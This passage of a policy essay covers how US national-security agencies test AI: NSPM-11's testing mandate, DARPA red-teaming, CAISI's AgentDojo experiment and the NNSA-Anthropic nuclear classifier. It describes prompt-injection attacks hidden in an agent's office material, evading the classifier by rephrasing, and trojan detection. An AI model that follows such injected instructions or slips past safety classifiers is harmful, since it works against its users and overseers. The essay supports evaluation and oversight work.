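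DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded similar work on attacks that deceive AI. Its GARD programme published testing tools that anyone can use, and in 2024 DARPA began handing the results to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. A newer programme, SABER, aims to build a red team to test battlefield AI, including the AI in autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. The team would combine attacks on the AI with cyber attacks, electronic warfare and physical tricks.

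DARPA announced SABER publicly in 2025, so outside researchers could propose methods. They may never learn how well those methods worked, because the government would likely classify a list of ways to fool a particular military vehicle.

### NSPM-11's test methods

NSPM-11 is supposed to produce common methods for testing AI across national security agencies. The White House gave the defence secretary (acting through the NSA director) and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit them. The methods should include ways to check that a highly secure system meets requirements and stays reliable in use.

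It is unclear whether officials met the deadline. The order requires them to submit the methods to two White House officials for review and then publish them only "where appropriate", so the work could be finished without the public seeing any of it.

The NSA has the staff and clearances to write tests for secret systems, and some test cases must stay secret or developers could train models to pass them. But the general procedure could be published, just as the AES cipher is public and only the keys are secret. A flaw in an unpublished procedure could affect every agency that relies on it, and few people would be able to notice it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues for verifiable evidence over "institutional faith".

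Other parts of NSPM-11 could help open methods reach classified networks. The Committee on National Security Systems, which approved AES for protecting secret information, must help write the new policy on governing AI. The policy should be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, so a test that becomes standard in those agencies could carry over to classified networks. Intelligence and defence agencies must also set up exchanges for sharing data and models across separate networks. If one office imported and adapted a public testing tool, others might be able to use it without repeating the work.

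### The civilian testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the obvious body to run an AI version of the AES contest. The Trump administration created it in June 2025 by renaming the US AI Safety Institute. Its job includes unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, and it works with companies through voluntary agreements. NSPM-11 does not mention CAISI or NIST, and the White House did not address the memorandum to the commerce secretary, who oversees both.

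An experiment the institute published in January 2025, before its name changed, shows what such a body can add to open research. It used AgentDojo, a public test in which an AI agent does office work such as handling email. Some of the material contains hidden instructions that try to make the agent do something harmful. New attacks developed with British government testers succeeded 81% of the time against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 11% for the best existing attack.

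The model is old, but the jump shows that an agency that tests its agent only against a fixed set of public attacks could think it much safer than it is. The institute also published its improvements to the test software, so an agency could run the improved version on its own network and add attacks that use realistic secret documents.

In September 2025 CAISI used a similar test to compare models and reported that agents built on one of DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American frontier models. CAISI has a mission to promote American AI, so others should repeat such comparisons, which they can do when the models and methods are public.

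### A nuclear safeguard built from secret knowledge

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear stockpile, has helped Anthropic try to stop people from using Claude to design nuclear weapons. Questions about reactors and nuclear medicine can look similar to questions about weapons. Anthropic could not safely solve this problem alone, because the people who best understand which questions are dangerous are bound by secrecy, and a company that explored the subject by itself might create Restricted Data.

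They divided the work so that the secrets stayed with the government:

1. NNSA staff tested Claude in a secure environment.
2. They drew up a list of signs that a conversation is dangerous, in a form that they could share with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations.
4. It tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial conversations, so it did not have to give the government its users' data.

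Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test conversations and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was about 96%. Anthropic had already begun using it on real conversations with Claude.

These are good results for a first version, but the test was small. If it included 100 harmless conversations, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3% even though the test produced no false alarms. At that rate, a million harmless conversations about nuclear topics would produce 30,000 false alarms. Anthropic did find false alarms in real use, when events in the Middle East led more people to ask about nuclear weapons. The classifier also missed about one in 19 harmful test conversations, and someone trying to evade it might succeed more often by rephrasing a question.

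Like the SHA correction, the classifier protected the public without revealing the secret behind it. But outsiders cannot read the NNSA's list or repeat the test, whereas anyone could read the SHA correction. Anthropic said it would share its approach with other AI companies through an industry group, which could at least extend the protection beyond Claude. An intelligence agency could divide the work in the same way to warn others about faults in its own models.

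### Alignment methods that are ready to use

An operator can apply a method without its authors' help if the published description is complete, others have tried to make the method fail, and there is a way to tell whether it is working. No alignment method meets these conditions as fully as the encryption standard AES, but some come close enough to be useful.

| Method | What an operator can do alone | What is still missing |
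|---|---|---|
| Changing one detail of an input, as in the template test | Run it exactly, with ordinary software | Old cases with known answers |
| Stopping fine-tuning early | Save copies of the model and test each one | An agreed limit on misbehaviour |
| Automated audits with Petri or Bloom | Run the published code on a separate network | A reliable check on the scoring |
| Trojan detection | Run published detectors | Evidence that they work on the operator's type of model |
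| Alignment training on ethical advice | Follow the general recipe | A standard for the quality of the data |
| Reading a model's internal activity | Little without specialists | A settled way to interpret the results |

An operator of a classified system could try the first three methods now. The template test is the easiest because the operator can read the result directly, without trusting another model's judgement. Early stopping needs more work because someone must decide, before seeing the results, how much misbehaviour is acceptable.

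Training on ethical advice shows why a general recipe is not enough. In Anthropic's experiment, the training had little effect unless Claude had first rewritten the advice to fit its constitution. An operator that followed the outline but did the rewriting badly could get almost no benefit, and might never notice if it tested the model only on ordinary chat.

Researchers who publish a method could reduce this risk by including something like the AES worked example. For an auditing tool, they could release 20 small models with known faults and report that the tool finds the faults in 18 of them. A classified operator would run the tool on the same 20 models first. If it found the faults in only nine, the operator would know that it had set the tool up wrongly or that the tool depended on something missing from the description. Language models vary too much for the result to match exactly,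 but a gap that large would almost never happen by chance. Even if the tool passed, the operator would still need to plant faults in copies of its own model to test whether the tool could find them there.

Much of this specification work remains to be done. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts and leaders ranked the areas where progress would most improve AI security. They placed specifications for top-level red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh for importance. The paper discloses that three of its authors work at a company that sells such services, though the rankings came from the wider group.

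To use the less finished methods, an agency would need people who already know them. NSPM-11 directed officials to begin setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of experts from outside government who could help when needed. The deadline was also 3 October, but officials only had to "initiate efforts" by then, which they could do without recruiting anyone. It is unclear how far they have got. The order does not specify whether members would get clearances in advance. If the clearance process started only after an agency found a fault, the faulty model could stay in use for months before members were allowed to see it.
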